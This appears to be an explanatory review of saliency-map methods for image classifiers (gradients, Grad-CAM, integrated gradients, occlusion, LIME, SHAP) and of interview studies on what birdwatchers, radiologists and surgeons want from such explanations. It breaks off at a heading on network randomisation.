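# Do saliency maps give the explanations that people want from image classifiers?

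## What is a saliency map and how is it computed?

An image classifier is a trained model that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes. A saliency map is a picture, usually a heat map laid over the image, that shows how much each part of the image counted towards one of those scores. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the map for that label might be red over the dog's face and blue over the lawn. The colours represent a grid of numbers produced by an attribution method, a procedure that gives each pixel or region of the input a number for its importance to one output of the model. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, describe such maps as the dominant way of explaining single decisions in computer vision.

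The classifiers in question are nearly all neural networks, and their size is the reason anyone needs the maps. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is already more than 150,000 numbers, as Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, point out, and the network combines them with millions of parameters. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, divide such a network into a backbone, which turns pixels into an internal description of the image, and a head, which turns the description into a prediction. The head usually computes a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$, and a final step called the softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

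$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Some methods compute the map from the raw score of a class and others from its probability. The choice matters because the probability can rise when the class's own score goes up or when the scores of other classes go down.

Most saliency maps are post hoc explanations, meaning they are computed after training for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. They are also local, meaning each map applies to one image and one class.

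A feature is a visual property that a classifier can respond to, such as the shape of a beak, a striped texture, or the marker that a hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A region is a place in the image, and attribution methods for images assign numbers to regions. Features and regions are easy to confuse, partly because many papers on attribution use "feature" to mean a single pixel value. But one region can contain many features (a bird's head has a shape, a colour and a texture), and the same feature can appear in many regions.

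They also disagree with one another, and a very small example, adapted from one in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, is enough to show how. Suppose a classifier gives a score for "zebra", and a photograph has two patches of stripes, one on the neck and one on the flank. Either patch is enough for the class. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the strength of the stripes in each patch, from 0 for an empty patch to 1 for a full one, and let the score be

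$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1).$$

In the photograph $x_1=x_2=1$, and the score is 1. With both patches empty the score is 0. How much did each patch count?

### The input gradient and Grad-CAM

The oldest of the standard answers comes from calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a classifier simple enough to need no explanation, a linear one, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

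$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient, and it has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel. To get a map, Simonyan and his co-authors take the largest absolute value among the three channels, $M_{ij}=\max_{ch}|w_{ij,ch}|$. This takes only one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. Each pixel's value in the map measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

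Raw gradients are appealing partly because the user has almost nothing to set, but they fluctuate quickly from one pixel to the next, so the maps look speckled. SmoothGrad, a later variant, averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added to reduce the speckling.

For the zebra, the gradient is 0 for both patches. At $x_1=x_2=1$ the sum is 2, well past the point where the score stops rising, so making a stripe on the neck slightly fainter doesn't change the score.

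Grad-CAM moves the same calculation from the pixels to a layer deep inside the network. It belongs to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image and record the responses in grids called feature maps. Each grid is high wherever its filter found a match. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell. They average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight for it, and then add the maps up by weight:

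$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 to keep only the places that count in favor of the class. Each positive number is the sum of the filter responses at that place, with each response weighted by how much the class score depends on that filter across the whole image.

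The user chooses which layer Grad-CAM uses. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, arguing that its filters respond to things like object parts and still preserve information about where those parts are. They found that maps from earlier layers separated classes much less well. The last layer is coarse, though. In two well-known networks of the time it was a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so in an image 224 pixels wide each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures come from enlarging that grid. Grad-CAM distinguishes between classes better than the finer pixel-level maps that the paper compares it with. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, while the pixel-level maps for the two classes are nearly identical.

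If the two zebra patches are two cells of a single feature map, Grad-CAM also gives 0 for both. The gradient is 0 at each cell, so the average is 0 and the map is blank.

### Integrated gradients and the reference image

Several researchers considered it a defect that a map could be blank for a score of 1. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate the problem with the one-variable function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x=2$ its gradient is 0, although only $x$ could have produced the output. They propose a rule called sensitivity, which says that if an input differs from a reference in only one variable and the outputs differ, that variable must get a nonzero number.

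The remedy requires a reference image, an "empty" input $x'$ that stands for the absence of anything to recognise. Integrated gradients is a method that walks in a straight line from the reference to the real image and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps. The numbers for all the pixels add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the image's score minus the reference's score. This property is called completeness. Each number is therefore a pixel's share of that difference, and a negative share means the pixel counted against the class.

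Along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the zebra's two patches fill in together. In the first half, the score rises with a slope of 1 for each patch. It reaches 1 at the midpoint, and both slopes are 0 after that. Each patch therefore gets $1\times\tfrac12=0.5$, and the two shares add up to the full score.

The map depends on the choice of reference. Sundararajan and colleagues advise a black image for object recognition, and tell users to check that the classifier's score for it is close to 0. They concede that an image of pure noise would signify absence just as well. The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is 0 for any pixel that already has the reference value, so with a black reference a black pixel gets 0 whatever the network does with it. This may be harmless in a photograph of a dog, but in an X-ray black pixels carry information. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) gives the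 example of a fracture that appears black, which the map would mark as unimportant. Shrikumar and colleagues, whose method DeepLIFT also uses a reference, suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use a black image for handwritten digits, where the background is black, and recommend several references when no single one is obvious.

The case for integrated gradients has always rested more on axioms than on experiments. Its inventors argued that it is the only method using a path from reference to image that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. These results don't help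 with choosing the reference, which the axioms take as given.

### Occlusion and LIME

One can also skip the calculus and cover things up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The importance of a patch is the loss when it alone disappears:

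$$R_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with patch }i\text{ covered})$$

In one picture, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In another, of a car, the lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in the network's last convolutional layer, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

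In occlusion, the user chooses the size and colour of the covering square and the distance between its positions. The square serves as the reference image because it defines what "absent" means. Occlusion doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the classifier has to run again for each position.

The classifier's score for the zebra stays at 1 when either the neck or the flank is covered, because the other is enough to produce that score. Occlusion measures a region's importance by how much the score drops when that region is covered, so it assigns 0 to both the neck and the flank.

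LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers many patches at once and works out the individual contributions by statistics. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier whatever, of text as well as images. For an image it runs as follows. An algorithm cuts the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The program then makes a large number of altered pictures, greying out a random set of superpixels in each, and records the classifier's score $f(z)$ for every altered picture $z$. A string $z'$ of ones and zeros notes which superpixels are still there. Finally the program fits a linear model $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i$ to the scores, giving more weight to pictures that are close to the original:

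$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is a distance between pictures, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short by allowing at most $K$ superpixels a nonzero $\phi_i$. Ribeiro and colleagues used $K=10$ in their image examples. The number $\phi_i$ is the slope for superpixel $i$ in the simple model, which is roughly how much that superpixel's presence adds to the score in pictures that resemble this one.

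LIME has more settings than any of the methods so far, and the result depends on them. The first is the segmentation, which determines which regions can have a number. If one superpixel includes both the zebra's neck and the grass behind it, later steps can't separate them. The default algorithm is Quick-Shift, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared it with others because segmentation is crucial to LIME's output. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the same problem in scanned documents. The number of altered pictures, or samples, also matters. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. The samples are random, so two runs on the same image can produce noticeably different maps, as Boggust and colleagues warn.

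The distance setting $\sigma$ gets less discussion, but it can also change the result. In the zebra example, there are four possible pictures: one with both patches, two with one patch missing, and one with both missing. Their scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5 for each patch. If a picture with one patch missing has half the weight of the original, and the picture with both missing has a quarter, each slope drops to a third. As $\sigma$ shrinks further, the picture with both patches missing, which is the only one with a different score, hardly counts, and the slopes approach 0. LIME can therefore agree with occlusion, with integrated gradients, or with neither, depending on $\sigma$.

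### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected to exactly this freedom. LIME's weights, they argued, were a matter of rule of thumb, and one could derive the right ones. They borrowed from cooperative game theory, which has long had a formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members, the Shapley value. Let the players join one at a time, in some order, and credit each with whatever the total gains on arrival. Then average over all possible orders. With $M$ regions, and $f(S)$ for the score when only the regions in the set $S$ are present, the share of region $i$ is

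$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The zebra has two patches, which can be added in two orders. If the neck is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the flank then adds nothing. In the other order, the flank adds 1 and the neck adds nothing. Each patch therefore contributes 0.5 on average.

Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They proved that it is the only additive scheme in which the shares add up to the model's output, a region that was absent to begin with gets a share of zero, and a region's share does not go down if the model changes so that the region contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values with the right weights. Those weights are infinite for the picture with every region present and the picture with every region absent, which forces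 the linear model to agree with the classifier on those two pictures.

The proof holds for a fixed way of removing regions, which the user must choose. A network cannot process an image with a hole in it, so SHAP's definition uses the model's expected output given the visible regions. This is hard to compute, so practical versions fill the hole with values from other images or with averages, as if the regions were independent. Computing the exact sum is also impractical, because fifty superpixels have $2^{50}$ subsets, more than a quadrillion. Programs therefore estimate the shares from a sample of subsets, so SHAP maps vary between runs, as LIME maps do.

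Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same result for the zebra, but they don't always. For a score of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, integrated gradients assigns the whole score to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed this example, acknowledge that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

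### Why the methods disagree

Shrikumar and colleagues present the zeros for the gradient and for occlusion as failures to detect something the network used. That seems too strong, because each zero is the correct answer to a different question. The gradient is zero because slightly weakening the stripe on the neck would not lower the score. Occlusion gives zero because covering the neck and leaving the flank visible would not lower it either, which is what a person needs to know if they want to find out how much the classifier's answer depended on that one patch. The shares of 0.5 correctly answer a third question, which is how to divide the credit for getting from an empty image to this one. A reader goes wrong by taking either zero to mean that the classifier ignored the stripes.

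Unlike the zebra classifier, a second classifier requires both patches. Its score is $x_1x_2$, which is also 1 when both patches are full and 0 when both are empty.

| Method | What the number measures | Either patch is enough | Both patches are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Filter response, weighted by its average effect on the class | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
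| Occlusion | Loss when this patch alone disappears | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME | Slope of a linear fit to altered pictures | between 0 and 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise along a straight line from the reference | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | Average share over all orders of arrival | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last two rows are the same in both columns, so someone who has only the Shapley map cannot tell whether covering one patch would leave the answer unchanged or destroy it. Occlusion does distinguish the two classifiers, but in the first column it doesn't show that the stripes mattered, and in the second its credits add up to 2 for a score of 1.

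### What a map leaves out

The description above assumes that the numbers in a saliency map are correct. Experiments are needed to check whether they match what a real network computes, but a map leaves out some information even if every number in it is right.

A saliency map assigns a number to each place in an image but doesn't identify which property of that place mattered. If the zebra's flank gets 0.5, that could reflect the stripes, the contrast of black and white, or the curve of the belly. Ribeiro and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no pattern of present and absent superpixels can express it. The Grad-CAM paper describes a milder form of the problem, in which the map located a cat but left it unclear why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. The paper's solution was to multiply the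 coarse map by a fine-grained one so that the stripes stood out. This helps a person guess the reason, but the person still has to supply the word "stripes", because nothing in the computation corresponds to it.

A saliency map also doesn't show how regions combine, as the two columns of the table illustrate. One number per region cannot record that two regions are substitutes, or that one matters only when the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues say at the end of their paper that they have not addressed the interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

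A saliency map applies only to the image it was computed for. The gradient describes how the network responds to very small changes to that image, and LIME and SHAP describe how it responds to altered versions of it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful locally without being faithful in general, because features that matter for one image may not matter for another. They proposed showing users a selection of explained images, chosen to cover as much of the model's behaviour as possible, but users still have to infer any general rule themselves.

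### Which methods people use now

The papers that introduced these methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, and their networks have dated more than the methods. An overview published in July 2025 by the research laboratory of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, still presented gradient maps, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP as the main ways of explaining an individual prediction (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*). Researchers are also still working on integrated gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) keeps the reference image and the completeness rule but reconsiders the path between the reference and the image being explained.

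The biggest change has been in the classifiers, many of which are now vision transformers. These cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and pass information between tokens through layers of "attention", a table of weights for how much each token draws on every other. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP work unchanged on transformers because they need only the model's inputs and outputs. The input gradient and integrated gradients also work. Grad-CAM is harder to apply because it is designed for the grids of a convolutional network, which a pure transformer doesn't have.

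Researchers have applied Grad-CAM to transformers anyway. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of papers that did this, found that 165 of them, about 94%, used purely token-based models, and only 10 used hybrids that keep some convolutional layers. With a purely token-based model, the user also has to choose how to rebuild a grid from the tokens, and according to the audit, this practice spread before there were settled conventions for doing or reporting it. The number of such papers peaked in 2024. The decline since then may reflect a move to methods made for transformers, but the audit's count for 2026 is incomplete. The audit also covered only papers that used Grad-CAM, so it can't show how often researchers chose other methods instead.

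The simplest transformer method uses the model's own attention weights as the explanation. As Gomez and Mouchère describe it, the method displays the last layer's attention from the special token used for classification to each patch. The resulting map has one cell per patch and is the same for every class, because the network computes the attention weights before the head computes any class score. Attention rollout extends the idea by following attention through all the layers, and other methods use gradients to make the map depend on the class. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) cites at least seven transformer-specific methods, including LeGrad and Attention Guided CAM, and adds its own.

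## What do users, clinicians and developers want to know?

The usefulness of a saliency map depends on what the person looking at it wants to know. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, argue that methods for explaining vision models often reflect what researchers can compute more than what users need. To study those needs, they interviewed 20 users of Merlin for about an hour each in July and August 2022. Merlin is a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose participants ranging from beginners who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists, and from people who hadn't realised that Merlin uses AI to people who build AI systems for a living.

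### What people asked for before seeing an explanation

The interview included a survey of ten kinds of question that someone might have about an AI system, such as what data it learned from, how well it performs, why it gave this answer and why it didn't give another. For every question, most or all of the participants said they either had a good idea of the answer or were curious about it. But when the interviewers asked how much trouble they would take to find out, half would not go far out of their way, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". The three who would write to the developers or experiment with the data all worked with AI.

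The participants were more specific about what would help them use the app. Eight wanted Merlin to display its confidence. Six wanted a general sense of what it could and couldn't do, and some of them had already tested it by imitating birds to fool it or clipping a recording to see whether the answer changed. One wanted the app to mark the part of a recording where it had detected each species, because several birds often sing at once. The participants expressed these wishes before the interviewers showed them any explanations, but the survey may have suggested some of the wishes.

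Doctors who read X-rays with the help of AI wanted similar things. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand, all of whom had used such a system for about four years, and 10 experts who develop AI for medical imaging. The radiologists wanted to know how often the system misses disease, how often it raises a false alarm, which findings it is bad at, and how it calculates its confidence scores. They did not expect to understand the algorithm. The AI experts put more weight on the training data, including which diseases it covered and in what proportions, which they thought would help users understand the system's behavior.

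### How people judged heat maps

Kim and colleagues then showed each Merlin user three photographs that the app had identified, one correctly and two wrongly, with four kinds of explanation for each. The heat map coloured the important regions red. The example-based explanation showed photographs of the same species that the model supposedly rated most similar. The concept-based explanation listed properties such as "long beak" with a number beside each. The prototype-based explanation drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each box with a similar part in another photograph. All four were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so people's reactions are evidence about the forms of explanation but not about their accuracy.

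Heat maps divided people more than any other kind of explanation. Some found them attractive and immediately clear, and a few said they helped show how the app had gone wrong. In one photograph, Merlin had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren. A participant who knew AI well noticed that the map did not highlight the areas that distinguish the two species, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow. But ten participants called the maps too coarse or uninformative, and a common remark was "It's just highlighting the bird." Three raised an objection that sharper maps would not fix. One of them asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Another wanted to know whether seeing the map would lead anyone to take a different photo.

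Fourteen participants liked the prototypes best. Prototype explanations also mark places in the photograph, so these participants were still interested in location. They wanted a few specific places and some indication of what the system matched each one with. The complaint about coarseness may be partly due to how the researchers drew the maps, although real Grad-CAM maps are coarse too.

The radiologists were far more positive. They said the heat map and the confidence level were the most essential things for a system to show, and one was mainly interested in the heat map. Several described reading the film and forming an opinion, then consulting the AI's output and going back to the film to compare. The heat map may appeal to them because it shows where to look again if the system has marked a spot they passed over.

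Some radiologists also wanted to know why the system had reached its conclusion. One said that knowing how it got to its answer "would make a real difference" to her trust. Other requests were for the system to tell a calcified nodule from a soft-tissue mass and to label each coloured region with its abnormality.

These interviews show support for heat maps, but that support needs some discounting. The interviewers asked about heat maps and confidence information by name, so the radiologists did not bring them up themselves. Participants did not see a common interface and may have had quite different displays in mind. The systems were also built to detect or locate abnormalities, so a heat map is partly the finding and partly an explanation of it. A doctor can also value a display that does not improve her accuracy, and measuring the effect on accuracy takes an experiment.

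Surgeons were less enthusiastic. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons and trainees from 12 countries about a system that outlines structures such as arteries in video of pituitary surgery. The system is a segmentation model, which labels regions of an image, and not strictly an image classifier. Each participant saw the same still frame with five kinds of added information and rated their agreement with five statements about each kind.

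| Display | What it represented | Mean of all five ratings | "I understand how the AI works" | Useful to my goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the model is at each place | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Certainty score | How sure it is about each structure | 4.08 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene resembles the training examples | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.83 | 3.49 |
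| Saliency map | Which regions mattered most to the model | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.38 |

The saliency map had the lowest mean, and it came last even for helping surgeons understand how the AI works, which is supposed to be its purpose. It scored lower than the two certainty displays by a statistically significant margin, but its differences from the similarity score and the nearest neighbours were not significant. When the surgeons ranked the displays by preference, the saliency map came second last, ahead of the nearest neighbours. They did not rank it significantly higher than the bare outlines with no explanation.

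Khan and colleagues drew these displays with illustration software, as Kim and colleagues had mocked up theirs. The researchers therefore chose where to put the colours, which weakens one of the surgeons' complaints, that the saliency map concentrated on obvious anatomy and neglected the dangerous borders between structures. The surgeons' preference for the map that showed the model's certainty over the one that showed importance is more informative. Both were coloured overlays on the same image, so the surgeons can't have been objecting to heat maps as such. One surgeon wrote of the saliency map, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

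The three groups disagree less than it seems. One interpretation is that people value a saliency map when they need help finding something. A radiologist looking for a faint shadow on a film doesn't know where the abnormality is, or whether there is one, whereas a birdwatcher can see the bird. The surgeons' display already outlined every structure, so a second layer of colour added little information about location. This interpretation explains both the radiologists' enthusiasm and the complaint about "just highlighting the bird", but the studies differed in too many other ways (country, task, method of asking) to confirm it.

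### Why a person's role does not settle the question

In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) come close to saying that each profession needs its own kind of explanation. They suggest that developers and theorists mostly want to check that a system is built properly, while ethicists and users care more about whether it does the right thing. They expect saliency maps to be immediately useful to developers and theorists, but warn that many attribution methods are unstable. Users and ethicists may find the maps hard to read when the highlighted region has no obvious meaning. When the region does look meaningful, they may fall into confirmation bias and take a plausible picture as proof that the system works.

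Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, think that such categories mix up what a person knows with what a person wants. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic system, but they bring very different medical knowledge to it. An auditor may want to inspect single predictions as closely as a developer does, without the developer's training. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe the two things separately. Knowledge can be formal (the theory in textbooks), instrumental (skill with the tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the wider social setting. Wants fall under seven objectives:

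- to debug or improve the model
- to check that it complies with rules
- to decide what to do with its output
- to justify an action that relied on it
- to find out how it uses one's data
- to learn about the subject
- to contest a decision

Almost anyone can have any of these objectives. Lawyers and activists may want to contest a decision about somebody else, and people with no background in machine learning may be the first to notice an error.

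Suresh and colleagues built the scheme from the literature and tested it by coding 58 papers, so on its own it is weaker evidence about what people ask than the interviews are. All 20 participants in the Merlin study were users, but they had several uses in mind for explanations: 14 hoped to learn to identify birds themselves, seven would use them to decide when to believe the app, four wanted to learn how to give it better photos or recordings, and three wanted to help the developers correct it. The radiologists were also users, but they wanted a quick way to report recurring mistakes, such as a system that kept flagging nipple shadows as abnormalities, which is a kind of debugging that the role-based schemes assign to developers.

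Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that a system is opaque only to someone who lacks a particular piece of knowledge. A developer can look up every parameter of a network and still not know why it classified a marsh wren as a house wren. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a developer and a regulator who study the same attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it has explained anything. Both can be reading it correctly if they came with different questions. The paper proposes a single record of each decision, with separate, marked answers to several questions, instead of a different explanation for each audience.

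### Seven questions

If grouping the requests by role doesn't work, we can group them by question instead. Seven questions about a classifier and its answer cover most of what people wanted in these studies.

1. Where in this image is the evidence? A radiologist asks this when she returns to the film to check a spot that she may have missed.
2. What property did the classifier see there? Someone who learns that a wren's head was important still doesn't know whether the eyebrow, the beak or the colour made the difference.
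3. Why did training make the classifier use that property? The AI experts in Thailand had something like this in mind when they asked for details of the training data.
4. Why this class and not that one? Birdwatchers with a small brown bird in front of them usually have two or three candidates.
5. When will it be wrong? This includes doubt about a single image as well as known weaknesses, and it is the only one of the seven that was prominent in all three studies.
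6. What change would alter the answer? One Merlin user wanted to know what to change in a photo so that the app would understand it better.
7. Is the decision one I can accept or contest? For a birdwatcher the stakes are a line in a notebook. For a patient they may be a treatment, and some automated decisions carry a legal right to object.

People often conflate the first three questions. "How does the model select features?" could mean any of them. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "marsh wren". One person might answer that it used the head, which is a place. Another might answer that it used the pale stripe above the eye, which is a property. A third might say that in the training photographs the stripe went with marsh wrens more reliably than anything else the network could easily detect, which is a fact about the past. All three answers could be true, and knowing one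 does not give you the others.

They also need different evidence. An accurate grid of numbers can show that the head mattered. To show that the stripe mattered, someone has to change only the stripe, for instance by painting it out, and run the classifier again. To find out why the network came to rely on the stripe, someone has to study the training, but the standard attribution methods work from a finished network and a single image. Even the developers may not know why, because, as Zednik notes, they choose the network's design and learning algorithm but not usually the values its parameters end up with.

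The word "select" adds to the confusion because it suggests that the network makes a new choice for each picture. In an ordinary classifier, training shapes what the network can respond to, and the trained network then applies the same fixed parameters to every image. Someone who asks how the model selects features may mean either the training or the response to a particular picture, but a saliency map covers only the response.

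### Maps that answer different questions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that knowing where a network looks doesn't tell anyone what it does with that part of the image. One figure shows a photograph of a husky and two heat maps for the same classifier, one of the evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky and the other of the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would find it reassuring because the colour lies on the dog, but the flute map shows that this pattern is no reason to believe either label. Rudin also criticises researchers for publishing maps only for the correct class, because readers then can't see that the maps for wrong classes are just as convincing. She grants that a map can help to show which parts of an image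 a classifier leaves out.

The figure is only one example, and maps for different classes don't always coincide. The Grad-CAM maps for the photograph of a cat and a dog covered different animals. But that photograph contained two objects, whereas the husky is alone in the frame, so there is little else for the flute map to highlight. Photographs used to tell similar species apart also usually show a single animal. The maps for "marsh wren" and "house wren" would both highlight the same bird, and perhaps the same part of its head.

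Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that much of the trouble comes from presenting maps without stating the question they are meant to answer. They sort maps by two features of that question. The first is whether it concerns one class by itself ("Why sports car?"), which they call pointwise, or a comparison ("Why sports car and not convertible?"), which they call contrastive. The second is how broad the category is. "Why car?" covers a whole group of classes, and the evidence for "car" may differ from the evidence for "sports car". The two features can combine, as in "Why car and not truck?" or "Why sports car and not other cars?"

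Most attribution methods start from the score of one class, and Elisha and colleagues adapt them by changing what they start from. For a comparison between classes $c$ and $d$, the starting point is the difference of the scores, $S_c-S_d$. For a group it is the sum of the scores of all its members. With Grad-CAM the effect is easy to see. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so if one leaves out the final step that removes negative numbers, the contrastive map is

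$$M^{c,d}=\sum_k\big(\alpha_k^c-\alpha_k^d\big)A^k=M^c-M^d$$

This is one class's map minus the other's. A region that counts equally for both classes cancels out, and a region that counts more for $d$ comes out negative. If the numbers behind the husky and flute maps were identical, the subtraction would leave a blank. But the numbers may differ even though the maps look alike, because programs usually rescale each heat map so that its strongest region is brightest. If the husky numbers were far larger, the subtraction would leave a third map of much the same shape. It would show that the dog's region counts more for "husky" than for "flute", but the reader would still have to guess what about the region made the difference.

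To test the adapted maps, Elisha and colleagues blacked out the pixels that each map ranked highest, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and recorded what happened to the classifier's probabilities. The measure depends on the question. For "Why car and not truck?", a map scores well if blacking out its top regions makes the car classes less probable and the truck classes more probable. The tests covered four networks and three collections of photographs, with five methods on the convolutional networks and five on the transformers. These are the scores for one convolutional network, ResNet-50, on the PASCAL VOC photographs, rounded to one decimal place, where higher is better:

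| Method | Sports car, not convertible | Sports car, not other cars | Car | Car, not truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | 25.5 | 5.2 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.8 | 4.7 | 42.1 | 33.0 |
| Score-CAM | 22.2 | 4.4 | 40.1 | 32.0 |
| SHAP | 16.4 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 23.2 |

The column headings are examples of each type of question, and the scores are averages over many classes. Iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network, came first on all four measures for every network and every collection. Elisha and two of his co-authors helped invent it. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on every measure, and the researchers report similar trends when they replaced the black pixels with blur or noise.

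Elisha and colleagues also conclude from the higher numbers in the last two columns that questions about groups are easier to answer than questions about single classes. That comparison is doubtful, since each column measures a different quantity. The "Car" column is meant to be the average fall in probability over all the classes in a group. Every group has at least five classes and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so by the printed formula this average can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. A score of 46 therefore can't be this average written as a percentage, and the paper doesn't explain the scale. The rankings within a column are safer to use, but without a random map for comparison, we can't tell from them how good even the best method is.

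The tests also don't show how badly a standard map does when someone reads it as an answer to "why not the other class?", because they used a version of each method adapted to the question at hand. The tests involved no people either. Elisha and colleagues assert that users rarely ask only why the classifier chose a class and often want a comparison. The Merlin interviews give this claim mixed support. The participants were curious about "why not" questions when they saw them in the survey, but one said they would never have thought of such questions, or even the plain "why" ones, without it.

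## Does the map show which features the classifier uses?

A saliency map can help answer any of these questions only if its numbers match what the network computes. Researchers call this faithfulness, and it is separate from whether the map makes sense to a person. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, and most people would think something had gone wrong. A map that highlighted the boat would look right to them but misrepresent what the classifier uses.

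Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the correct map to compare with. Researchers instead damage the network to see whether the map changes, delete the pixels that the map ranks highest to see whether the classifier's score falls, or build a task for which they already know the answer. Nearly all of these tests measure whether the map marks the right region, not whether anyone could tell from the map which feature in that region mattered.

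### Randomising the network

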